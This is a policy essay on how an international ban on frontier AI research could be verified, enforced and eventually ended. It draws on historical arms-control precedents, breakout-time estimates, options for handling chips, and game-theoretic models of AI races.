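Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 mechanisms for enforcing such a ban. He has three kinds of violator in mind: a secret state project, an established AI company, and academics with few resources. Not all of the mechanisms are verification in the usual sense, because some only discourage or prevent forbidden work. They fall into four groups according to what officials would watch or control:

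| Object of attention | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| People (12) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; searches for unknown ones; interviews; lie detection; sting operations; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; controlled workplaces; signed statements of compliance; education for researchers; warnings from national leaders |
| Code, data and records (6) | Automated code review; checks of training runs for new methods; checks of training data; record-keeping; search warrants; protection of existing algorithms and data |
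| Experiments, models and chips (8) | Monitoring of what users ask models to do; classification of chip workloads; chips that run only approved models; tests for unexplained gains; preventing models that can do AI research; stopping the spread of such models; monitoring of chip-design software; monitoring of chip factories |
| Plans and publications (2) | Advance registration of research; review before publication |

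Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies offer the best chance of finding a secret project. His model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Signed statements are the weakest way of checking people, because a government prepared to break a treaty could easily find, say, five employees from different departments to swear that their company was doing no banned research.

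The most useful check on code may be to examine training runs at monitored sites for new methods. A secret team could test ideas on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit a discovery fully, and most large clusters would be under inspection. The check fails if the team has enough hidden chips for both steps. Protecting existing algorithms is a weaker measure because it only delays a cheater, and a valuable secret may be small enough for an employee to remember. The delay could still be long. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that developers' own techniques can change the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, that is nearly four years of progress.

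Search warrants would let inspectors look for the notes and code that a research project leaves behind. But the MIRI draft requires consensus on its executive council before a surprise inspection, and the council's initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse a surprise inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

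Inspectors could use software to screen the questions and answers that pass through monitored chips for signs that AI systems are doing banned research. AI companies already screen for other dangerous uses, but proving to foreign inspectors that they had screened everything would be much harder. Restricting chips to approved models looks less promising. The nearest precedent is copy protection on films and software, which people have repeatedly broken. Officials would also have to establish that an approved model couldn't do AI research.

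Advance registration would stop some researchers from breaking the rules by accident and leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses. Review before publication could keep a dangerous method from spreading, but it reveals little about cheating, because researchers on a secret project don't have to publish.

### Whether only a few thousand people matter

Monitoring people is practical only if there are few of them. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 listed contributors to six leading models. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top developers employ about 5,000 technical staff. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands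 a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter for monitoring.

He also expects a ban to shrink the field, because most researchers obey the law and investors would leave. He informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold fall that takes 4.2 years at today's rate of threefold a year would take at least 42 years. Progress might slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could pick the most promising ideas.

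These estimates assume that people do the research. Scher thinks AI may be doing a substantial share of it, or perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that AI is likely to automate research on algorithms early, because the research is mostly intellectual work and developers can use the results in their next training run. If a capable model supplied the expertise, someone with only basic knowledge could run a project, and the number of people to watch would rise from thousands towards tens of millions.

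A hypothetical example shows how small such a project could be. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters could do useful AI research. Eight H100s running at a tenth of their peak rate would produce about 4,000 tokens a second, enough to run 80 copies continuously at 50 tokens a second each. The owner could legally keep another eight chips outside a monitored site and use them for experiments. By Barnett's count, eight chips were enough to develop half of the innovations he studied.

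Automation would also reduce the number of people who could report a hidden site. If AI let ten people do the work of 200, the yearly chance of exposure in the earlier example would fall from 87% to about 10%.

AI systems that do research are easier to supervise than human researchers in one respect, because inspectors at a monitored site could read everything a model writes without raising the same objections as reading an employee's messages. But this would not help with hidden chips, which Scher considers the hardest part of the problem. The claim about a few thousand people was reasonable for frontier development in 2025. If an agreement began after AI could do most of the research, governments would have to find nearly all the chips instead.

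Scher suggests preventing such models from being built, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research ability. Such a rule wouldn't stop people from using capable models they had already copied, and testers can't yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

### Nuclear secrecy, Asilomar and the bioweapons ban

Governments and scientists have restricted research before. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. A French group published anyway, but American journals soon began holding papers back. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the American papers had stopped, guessed that the United States was building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

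After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The law kept many details out of print, but the basic knowledge still spread. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which it copied for its first test in 1949. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb from public sources, and they succeeded. Bombs remained rare largely because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make. Advanced chips are also hard to make, which gives an AI ban similar protection, but each improvement in algorithms weakens that protection by reducing the computing power needed.

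Cryptography is a closer match to AI because it is also software. Until 1996 the United States controlled encryption as a munition, which hindered companies that wanted to export it. But copies of PGP, an encryption program Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, soon spread abroad over the internet.

In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories largely complied. At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, scientists replaced the halt with safety guidelines that still ruled out the most dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The official American rules that followed bound only institutions with federal funding, and in 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the government had not yet approved. Asilomar shows that scientists may accept a short halt when they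 fear their own experiments, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a ban that could last decades and end many careers.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, and the treaty helped make such weapons illegitimate. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

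The programme's secrecy shows a serious risk in relying on whistleblowers. If each employee had an independent 1% chance of speaking out every year, the programme could not have stayed hidden for so long. Many of its staff knew only their own part, and none had a safe way to contact foreign inspectors. The MIRI draft would give whistleblowers anonymous channels and offer asylum to them and their families, but a government could still keep its researchers from leaving.

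### Scientific freedom and lost benefits

A research ban lets officials decide which ideas people may explore. To enforce it, they might interview scientists, track their jobs and inspect their work computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He favours automated checks that report only suspected violations, with people intervening when necessary. These checks would limit what inspectors see, but a government could still be tempted to widen the list of banned subjects.

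Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would threaten freedom more, because it could give a handful of people unrivalled power. This is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly close, because anyone who considers it remote would see the restrictions as a guaranteed loss of freedom now in exchange for protection against an unlikely danger.

The ban would also prevent advances other than stronger chatbots. More efficient algorithms and chips would make existing AI cheaper and reduce its electricity use, but the draft would forbid much of the research behind them. Supporters answer that doctors and engineers could keep improving specialised systems. That would preserve part of the benefit, but specialised systems have often improved by borrowing general methods such as the transformer, and there would be fewer new general methods to borrow.

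Secrecy also makes verification harder. International nuclear inspectors read scientific journals for signs of undeclared work, and AI inspectors could do the same. If honest researchers stopped publishing, inspectors would know less about what was possible, while a secret project could build on everything already in print.

Governments could reduce the harm to researchers by paying them for other work. In 1994 the United States, Russia and other partners opened a centre in Moscow that funded peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists, so that they would not sell their skills abroad. A similar fund could move AI researchers into safety work or medicine. It would be cheap compared with the industry's spending on chips, though the most sought-after researchers would still give up very large salaries.

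## Answering violations and ending the moratorium

Inspectors can report that a country is training a banned model, but they can't make the country stop. Arms control treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention deal with suspicion in stages. Under a similar AI treaty, if 20,000 chips were missing from a country's accounts, other members would first ask it to explain. If the explanation didn't satisfy them, they could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site. The treaty's governing body would then decide whether the country had broken the rules, and members would choose a response.

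MIRI wants challenge inspections to be possible within 24 hours of a credible concern, but its current draft would let the United States or China block one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. The United States and China, whose membership matters most, might not join without one. The earlier text would also treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the council would not have to prove a motive.

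The inspection is worth the delay because many alarms would be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country cheats in five years out of 100, and that monitoring catches 60% of violations but raises a false alarm in 5% of honest years. Over a century, monitoring would catch three violations and raise almost five false alarms, so an alarm would be real only about 39% of the time. If a challenge inspection had the same error rates but failed for different reasons, and it also found a violation, that figure would rise to 88%.

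### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks the agreement needs to build what the agreement bans. Governments can stop a violator only if:

time to notice + time to confirm + time to decide + time for the response to work < breakout time

Suppose inspectors notice a secret project after 30 days, spend 15 days confirming it, and wait another 15 for the council to decide. If the breakout time is 45 days, the violator finishes before the council votes. If it is a year, governments have about ten months left, which may be enough for sabotage but not for sanctions. If it is ten years, they can try sanctions first and still have time for stronger measures.

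Breaking a training limit takes much less time than building superintelligence. A large data centre could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within hours, but the resulting model would probably be weaker than many already in use. A low limit therefore gives governments some extra time to respond, though nobody knows how much.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium. The limits were meant to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, at a year or more. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the limits. In 2024 the US Secretary of State put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

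For AI, *AI breakout time* proposes a target of at least two to three years. Progress is hard to predict because each model helps developers build the next. If a pause designed to give three years gave only one, there would still be time to respond, but a pause designed to give one year might give only four months. The essay estimates that, at the current pace, AI could fully automate its own improvement within one to two years, so freezing development at today's frontier might not meet the target. It suggests destroying some of the leading models. But a violator could start from the best freely downloadable models, which the essay estimates are only six to eight months behind the leaders, so governments would probably have to restrict chips as well.

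Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power doubles every six months during a pause. The lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier if it cheated at the start, but only 5.74 months if it cheated two years later. The agreement becomes unsustainable once breakout time falls below 6.89 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring would sustain the agreement until month 31.8, still more than two years short of the five-year pause that the model examines. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, but they suggest that a long moratorium should limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

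### What to do with the chips

Governments can lengthen breakout time by removing hardware, but they lose some of the benefits of AI. If GPT-6 Astra took five months to train on 100,000 chips, as Fithian estimates, the run used about 15 million chip-days. A government that expelled the inspectors and took back one million similar chips could repeat the run in 15 days, if the work could be divided perfectly. With 10,000 hidden chips, it would need about four years. Superintelligence would presumably take more than one such run, so these are comparisons of speed, not estimates of the full breakout time.

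| What happens to the chips | Time to repeat the run | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Training-capable chips stay in monitored sites | 15 days with a million chips | Stronger models |
| Inference-only chips replace them | 4 years with 10,000 hidden chips | Stronger models and most chances to train their own |
| Governments remove AI chips and close the factories | A decade or more | Eventually, almost all AI that needs specialised chips |

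The MIRI draft takes the first approach, as does Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China move their chips to licensed sites and audit each other's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the end-2025 stock would be about 330,000 H100-equivalents, although a single site that large would be hard to hide. The larger risk is an open breach, in which a government keeps the chips at its monitored sites and tells the inspectors to leave.

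A phase-out, as in the hardwired pause, greatly reduces that risk once the old chips are gone. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, after three years the 10,000 hidden chips would need only 56 days to match the original run. A government that controlled an advanced factory could also resume making training-capable chips, perhaps within months, because the designs already exist.

To prevent this, governments could close the factories too. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for focusing on chip production because data centres are easy to hide and chip factories are not, although only small data centres are easy to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

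AI chips wear out within several years, so closing the factories would gradually end even the permitted uses of AI. Closing only the memory or packaging lines would spare most other electronics, but would leave more of the industry in place for a country to rebuild from. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models. They admit that this may leave too little time to stop a violator, and they rely on strong verification and governments willing to act.

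### Sanctions, seizure and attack

Under the MIRI draft, members would respond to a banned AI project first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could use cyberattacks to interrupt the project, then seize or disable its hardware. In extreme cases they could destroy it, while trying to limit harm to everyone else. The same measures would apply to members and non-members.

The early measures are safer but slower. A government can lift sanctions if it learns that an alarm was false, but it can't undo an attack that killed the staff of a legal data centre. Members would therefore want stronger evidence before taking stronger action, and would need time to collect it. When breakout time is short, they might have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and waiting until it is too late. This is a strong reason to keep fewer training-capable chips.

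MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can respond to dangerous weapons programmes. Many states imposed severe sanctions on North Korea, which still built nuclear weapons, and saboteurs repeatedly damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Nuclear deterrence has so far limited the consequences, but MIRI says a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, so the same enforcement record would be a failure for an AI moratorium.

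Neither example shows how to punish the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, economies large enough to make sanctions expensive for whoever imposes them, and a veto on the UN Security Council. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the great powers would face only minor material pressure and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters less to a country that expects advanced AI to make foreign trade unnecessary. Finke mentions a stronger mechanism, in which each country holds a key to the other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding the key, but his proposal does not depend on this.

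If one superpower violates the moratorium, the other's most credible response may be to start training again. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a government that restarts development after discovering a breach if regaining its position is worth the extra cost and danger. A government can carry out this threat without killing anyone or getting the council's approval. But doing so would restart the race that the moratorium was supposed to prevent, and the threat works only if the government discovers the breach early enough to catch up.

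### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states can restrain each other without a long treaty negotiation. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether or not that state could control the system. Each state would expect sabotage and therefore decide not to try.

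The sabotage would begin covertly, with spies learning how the project worked. Hackers or bribed employees could then corrupt its data or make its chips fail more often. If that was not enough, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could protect a data centre by building it underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary one, the total cost would reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

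This form of deterrence has the advantage of being faster than sanctions. A successful cyberattack could stop a training run within hours, and it doesn't require a council to agree. Hendrycks and colleagues sharply criticize voluntary moratoria. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt, and that states will break a treaty nobody can verify or enforce. This criticism applies less to the MIRI draft, which includes inspections and the possible use of force.

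The main weakness is that rivals may disagree about which project deserves an attack. Both sides can check a training run against a FLOP limit, but each government has to judge for itself whether a project is "destabilizing". Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as useful cover for saboteurs, but it could also lead a government to blame a rival for a bug in its own software and retaliate. Hidden sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary failure and not realise that anyone has carried out a threat.

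Open attacks send a clearer message but could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this danger by having states agree in advance what kinds of sabotage to expect, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest states could share off-switches. With these additions, MAIM would need much of the same verification as a moratorium. MAIM is also not meant to last for decades, so sabotage could help enforce a long moratorium but would not replace one.

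### Countries outside the agreement

A country that stays out of the moratorium can attract researchers who want to avoid it, sell AI services more cheaply than companies that comply, or try to build superintelligence itself. Members would have to pay to monitor that country. MIRI notes that these costs are highest at first, when there are few members to share them and many outsiders to monitor.

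Under its plan, poorer countries that joined would receive technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest.

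Denying chips should work well against most countries if both superpowers and the main suppliers join. An outsider would struggle to make new chips as its existing ones wore out. Algorithms would be harder to contain. MIRI expects an outsider with few chips would need many years to overcome its disadvantage through research, but a leaked method could reduce that time.

Using force against states outside the treaty has a weak legal basis. A treaty doesn't normally bind a state that never accepted it, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. If the United States and China both wanted action against a smaller country, they might persuade the council to approve it. Other governments could reasonably object that the two strongest AI powers had written a rule they would never enforce against themselves.

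Members could also become outsiders by withdrawing. The MIRI draft would require a departing country to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it afterwards if it raced towards superintelligence. This would prevent a country from escaping the restrictions by leaving, provided that it cooperates.

### How other treaties end

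Finke surveyed nine agreements on weapons and the environment. None set conditions for ending the agreement for everyone once its purpose had been achieved. Their exit clauses mostly dealt with individual members that wanted to leave early. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several governments still don't accept that North Korea's withdrawal was valid.

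He grades seven possible rules for loosening an AI agreement. "Accuracy" is how well a rule tracks whether the danger has passed, and "sovereignty" is how much freedom it leaves each country.

| Rule | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit rule | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
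| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Decide the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. For example, governments could easily disagree about whether an AI system or its user had caused an incident. The general pattern, that the rules easiest to apply tend to be less informative about safety, is still useful.

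Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. These conditions would have to cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would drop the withdrawal clause.

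The plan gives governments time to learn before they write a safety standard, but it makes ending the agreement too easy. If extending it requires everyone's consent, a government that wants to resume training can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, but this would help only if that government had no veto in the group. Four months' notice also gives much less protection than the 12-month dismantling period in the MIRI draft, especially if the departing country keeps its chips.

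### A date, a standard or a vote

A fixed end date is simple and reassures countries that they aren't giving up AI forever. But safety researchers may not finish by then, and companies that expect the ban to expire can also spend its last year stockpiling chips and preparing training runs, so that progress resumes rapidly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that catches up after a pause by using the computing power that accumulated during it. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities lowers the total risk, even if researchers learn nothing from the pause. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the AI already in use is more capable by then and poses more danger during the pause.

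Governments could reduce the surge by raising the training limit in steps, as Finke envisages. If they raised it tenfold each year from 10^24 FLOP, it would reach 10^27 after three years, and officials could stop at any step if new models behaved dangerously. This would be slower and safer than lifting every limit at once, but inspectors would have to stay in place throughout.

Making the end of the moratorium depend on a safety standard addresses the danger directly. Scher and colleagues suggest requirements including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) and expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, proposes lifting the halt once people have justified confidence that development would not cause a catastrophe. Until then, the list of permitted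 AI activities would grow as understanding improved.

Confidence that AI systems are safe is hard to turn into a test. Companies would have billions of dollars at stake and would work hard to pass, whether or not their systems were safe. Finke describes a model that testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had accepted the first result as evidence of safety, it would have ended too early.

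AI systems might never pass a stricter test. Many developers think nobody can mathematically prove an advanced AI system safe, so a treaty that demanded proof could become a permanent ban. Researchers may also need to study stronger models to learn how to control them, which a moratorium would stop them from building. Scher and colleagues propose a closely monitored international project for this research, but it would carry some of the risk the moratorium was meant to avoid.

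A vote lets governments weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when they signed. In the forum discussion *New report*, one participant responds to the charge that the MIRI draft has no exit plan. The participant says its governing body can decide once developers produce credible safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Under the treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, particular kinds of training above the limit would need approval from two-thirds of the council. In an emergency, a director could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change.

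If ending the moratorium requires a unanimous vote, a country that benefits from the freeze can keep it in place after the danger has passed. A majority vote may instead let governments eager for economic growth lift it too soon. Under Plan A, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

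The best arrangement is probably to set a fixed date for an expert assessment and a vote, and to keep the limits in force unless members agree to loosen them. The ban might then last too long, but governments can correct that mistake later and may be unable to correct a premature restart. However, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off than before by using up political support and a country's lead while more chips accumulate.

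### Whether a moratorium would serve authoritarian rule

A government that enforced a moratorium would know where the large computers were, what people trained on them and where AI researchers worked. It could refuse computing power to a critical newspaper or call an opponent's research illegal. A dictatorship would gain another excuse to watch its scientists, and the ban on helping researchers abroad could become a way to stop them from leaving. Because the agreement might last for decades, officials could keep these powers long after the reason for them was gone.

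Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the agreement in this way, but they defend the chip controls, like the research ban, by arguing that superintelligence would concentrate power more. They say that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, perhaps one to ten people would control it and might gain enough economic and military power to rule permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government almost impossible to remove. A moratorium would delay superintelligence, giving legislatures and courts time to set rules for who controls it.

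The reply is also weaker here if superintelligence is far away, and it assumes that the builders could control what they built. A ban on training wouldn't stop governments from using existing AI for surveillance, and it could protect the companies and governments that already have the best models.

Monitoring research also threatens freedom more than monitoring chips does. Most people will never own 17 H100s, and inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre without learning much about anyone's private life. Restrictions on research limit what people may study, teach and publish, so the charge of authoritarianism is much stronger there. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, public transparency and oversight by several countries. These safeguards would help in countries with independent courts but would do little for researchers elsewhere. Governments could limit the damage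 by giving the research controls their own expiry date, so that officials would have to justify them again even if the limits on chips continued.

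## Whether lead time favours negotiation over a panicked buildup

Treaties, chip registers and inspection devices take years to prepare, so the chances of a moratorium depend partly on how early governments begin. Lead time is the time between when governments recognise the danger and when somebody could build the dangerous system. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik guessed that governments would be more likely to cooperate if they began thinking about AI decades before strong AI became feasible. He expected that with less time they would panic and build up their own defences.

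Tomasik's argument has four steps: governments recognise the danger decades early; the system is still so distant that no country expects to lose the race during a few months or years of talks; in that time, countries develop ways to inspect each other and come to trust those methods; and the talks then succeed. He offered this as one of several reasons for a "gut feeling" that public discussion of AI arms races was not too risky. He gave no evidence for the argument, and each step could fail separately.

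### Why recognising the danger is not enough

A government can understand the danger and still race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will choose the 10% risk, even though losing control could kill everyone.

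In this example, the United States does better by holding back only if the chance that China builds the system is below 10%. Earlier warning doesn't lower that chance unless governments use the time to make agreements they can verify. Better safety research could even make racing more attractive. If it reduced the American risk of losing control to 2%, the United States would race unless it was at least 98% sure that China wouldn't.

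Cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, reasoned this way long before the current race. When the philosopher David Chalmers, whom Tomasik quotes, discussed the risks of an intelligence explosion with them, they agreed that the armed forces wouldn't try to prevent AI that could cause one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

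Whether a country fears losing during the talks also depends on how suddenly AI improves. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly. If they grew gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene. A country that expects sudden progress may therefore be afraid to pause even when superintelligence is far away, because it can't be sure when it will arrive.

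Tomasik thought a country would lose little by delaying, because most AI research was public. That was reasonable in 2013, but frontier companies have since become secretive, so a government now has to guess how close its rival is.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model's main variables.

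A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if a disaster occurs. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and that e is 1. The weaker team gains nothing if it loses, so it gives up all safety and scores 0.6. The stronger team has to score slightly more to win, so its safety can be at most about 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

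Now let e be 0.5. If the stronger team chooses safety s, the weaker one can win only by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. It will do so if s − 0.2 is greater than 0.5s, the value of letting the stronger team win. That happens when s is above 0.4, so the stronger team stops there and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, with two teams that know each other's capability:

winner's safety = gap in capability ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

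Races are most dangerous when they are close, which counts against long lead times because a country that is behind can use the extra years to catch up. If the teams stayed as hostile as before while the gap between them shrank from 0.2 to 0.1, the winner would take half as much care.

The effect of information is stranger. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of μ/(2e). With μ set at 1, the model gives these average risks of disaster:

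| What each team knows | Risk when e = 1 | Risk when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues called it surprising that information increases the risk. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and one that knows it is barely ahead has to respond. But the right-hand column shows that the effect can reverse. Two moderately hostile teams are in less danger when each knows the other's strength than when each knows only its own. Governments always know something about their own programmes, so that comparison is probably the more useful one for them.

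This matters for inspections because a treaty can fail. If two countries declared their chips for years and then expelled each other's inspectors, they would start racing with unusually good information about each other's strength. In the model, that would be more dangerous than if they had no information at all. But if their hostility was moderate, it would be less dangerous than if each knew only its own strength.

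More teams also make the race more dangerous. With n teams that know nothing, the safety level is μ/(ne), so 12 fully hostile teams would each choose about 0.08 and face a 92% risk of disaster, compared with 50% for two. Lead time would help if governments used it to reduce the number of competitors or their hostility. The model doesn't show whether they would, because the teams in it have no way to agree to stop.

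### When each side would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman think that states have a better option than the race model allows, because they face a trust dilemma in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If the other state holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q is above one-ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation. They rate racing so low because it could lead to a pre-emptive attack by the rival, loss of control over the AI, or the concentration of power in the few people who command it.

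*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the same race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. It assumes that countries care more about relative capability than absolute safety. Defeat by a rival seems immediate and misalignment seems remote, so each country cuts safety work to a minimum. On this assumption, a long lead time could make cooperation harder, because the shared danger would seem more remote while the rivalry was already present.

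The two readings disagree about how dangerous the race is, and a game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) allows that disagreement to be put in numbers. Two players who both develop AI safely get 59 each. If both develop it unsafely they get 68 each, and a player who is unsafe alone gets 121.6 while the safe one gets 5.4. A disaster would cost unsafe players everything they had won. Their average winnings therefore depend on its probability:

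| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Trust dilemma |
| 95% | 59 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 | Safety is better whatever the other does |

If the risk of disaster is below about 13%, the players prefer a mutual race to mutual safety. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma at a risk of 51.5%, and safety becomes the better choice in every case above 92.1%. The prizes are invented, and the game counts a disaster only as the loss of one's winnings. A government that considered human extinction much worse than losing a race would choose restraint at a lower risk.

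Even in a trust dilemma, how confident a player must be that the other will choose safety varies a great deal. At a 60% risk, a player in this game should choose safety only if it is at least 68% sure that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman's 11% depends on the payoffs they chose, so it doesn't show that weak inspections would be enough. Tomasik's argument depends on leaders coming to believe that the race is very likely to end badly, and they could learn about AI decades early without believing that.

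*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives more support to early action. It models two firms choosing how fast to develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as the leader moves further above a safety threshold. Safety research raises the threshold over time. When the firms are tied, both pause if they are only a little above the threshold, but race if they are far above it. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour restraint. However, under one condition on how the firms value the future, two firms that start tied at the threshold always race. The model is about companies, but it suggests that a pause is easier to sustain before a technology is far ahead of the means of controlling it.

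### How long treaties took

Past arms control agreements give some idea of how long negotiations last. The table shows the time from the first serious proposal to the first inspections under each agreement.

| Agreement | Proposal | Signature | First inspections | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | Never | Never | Failed within a year |
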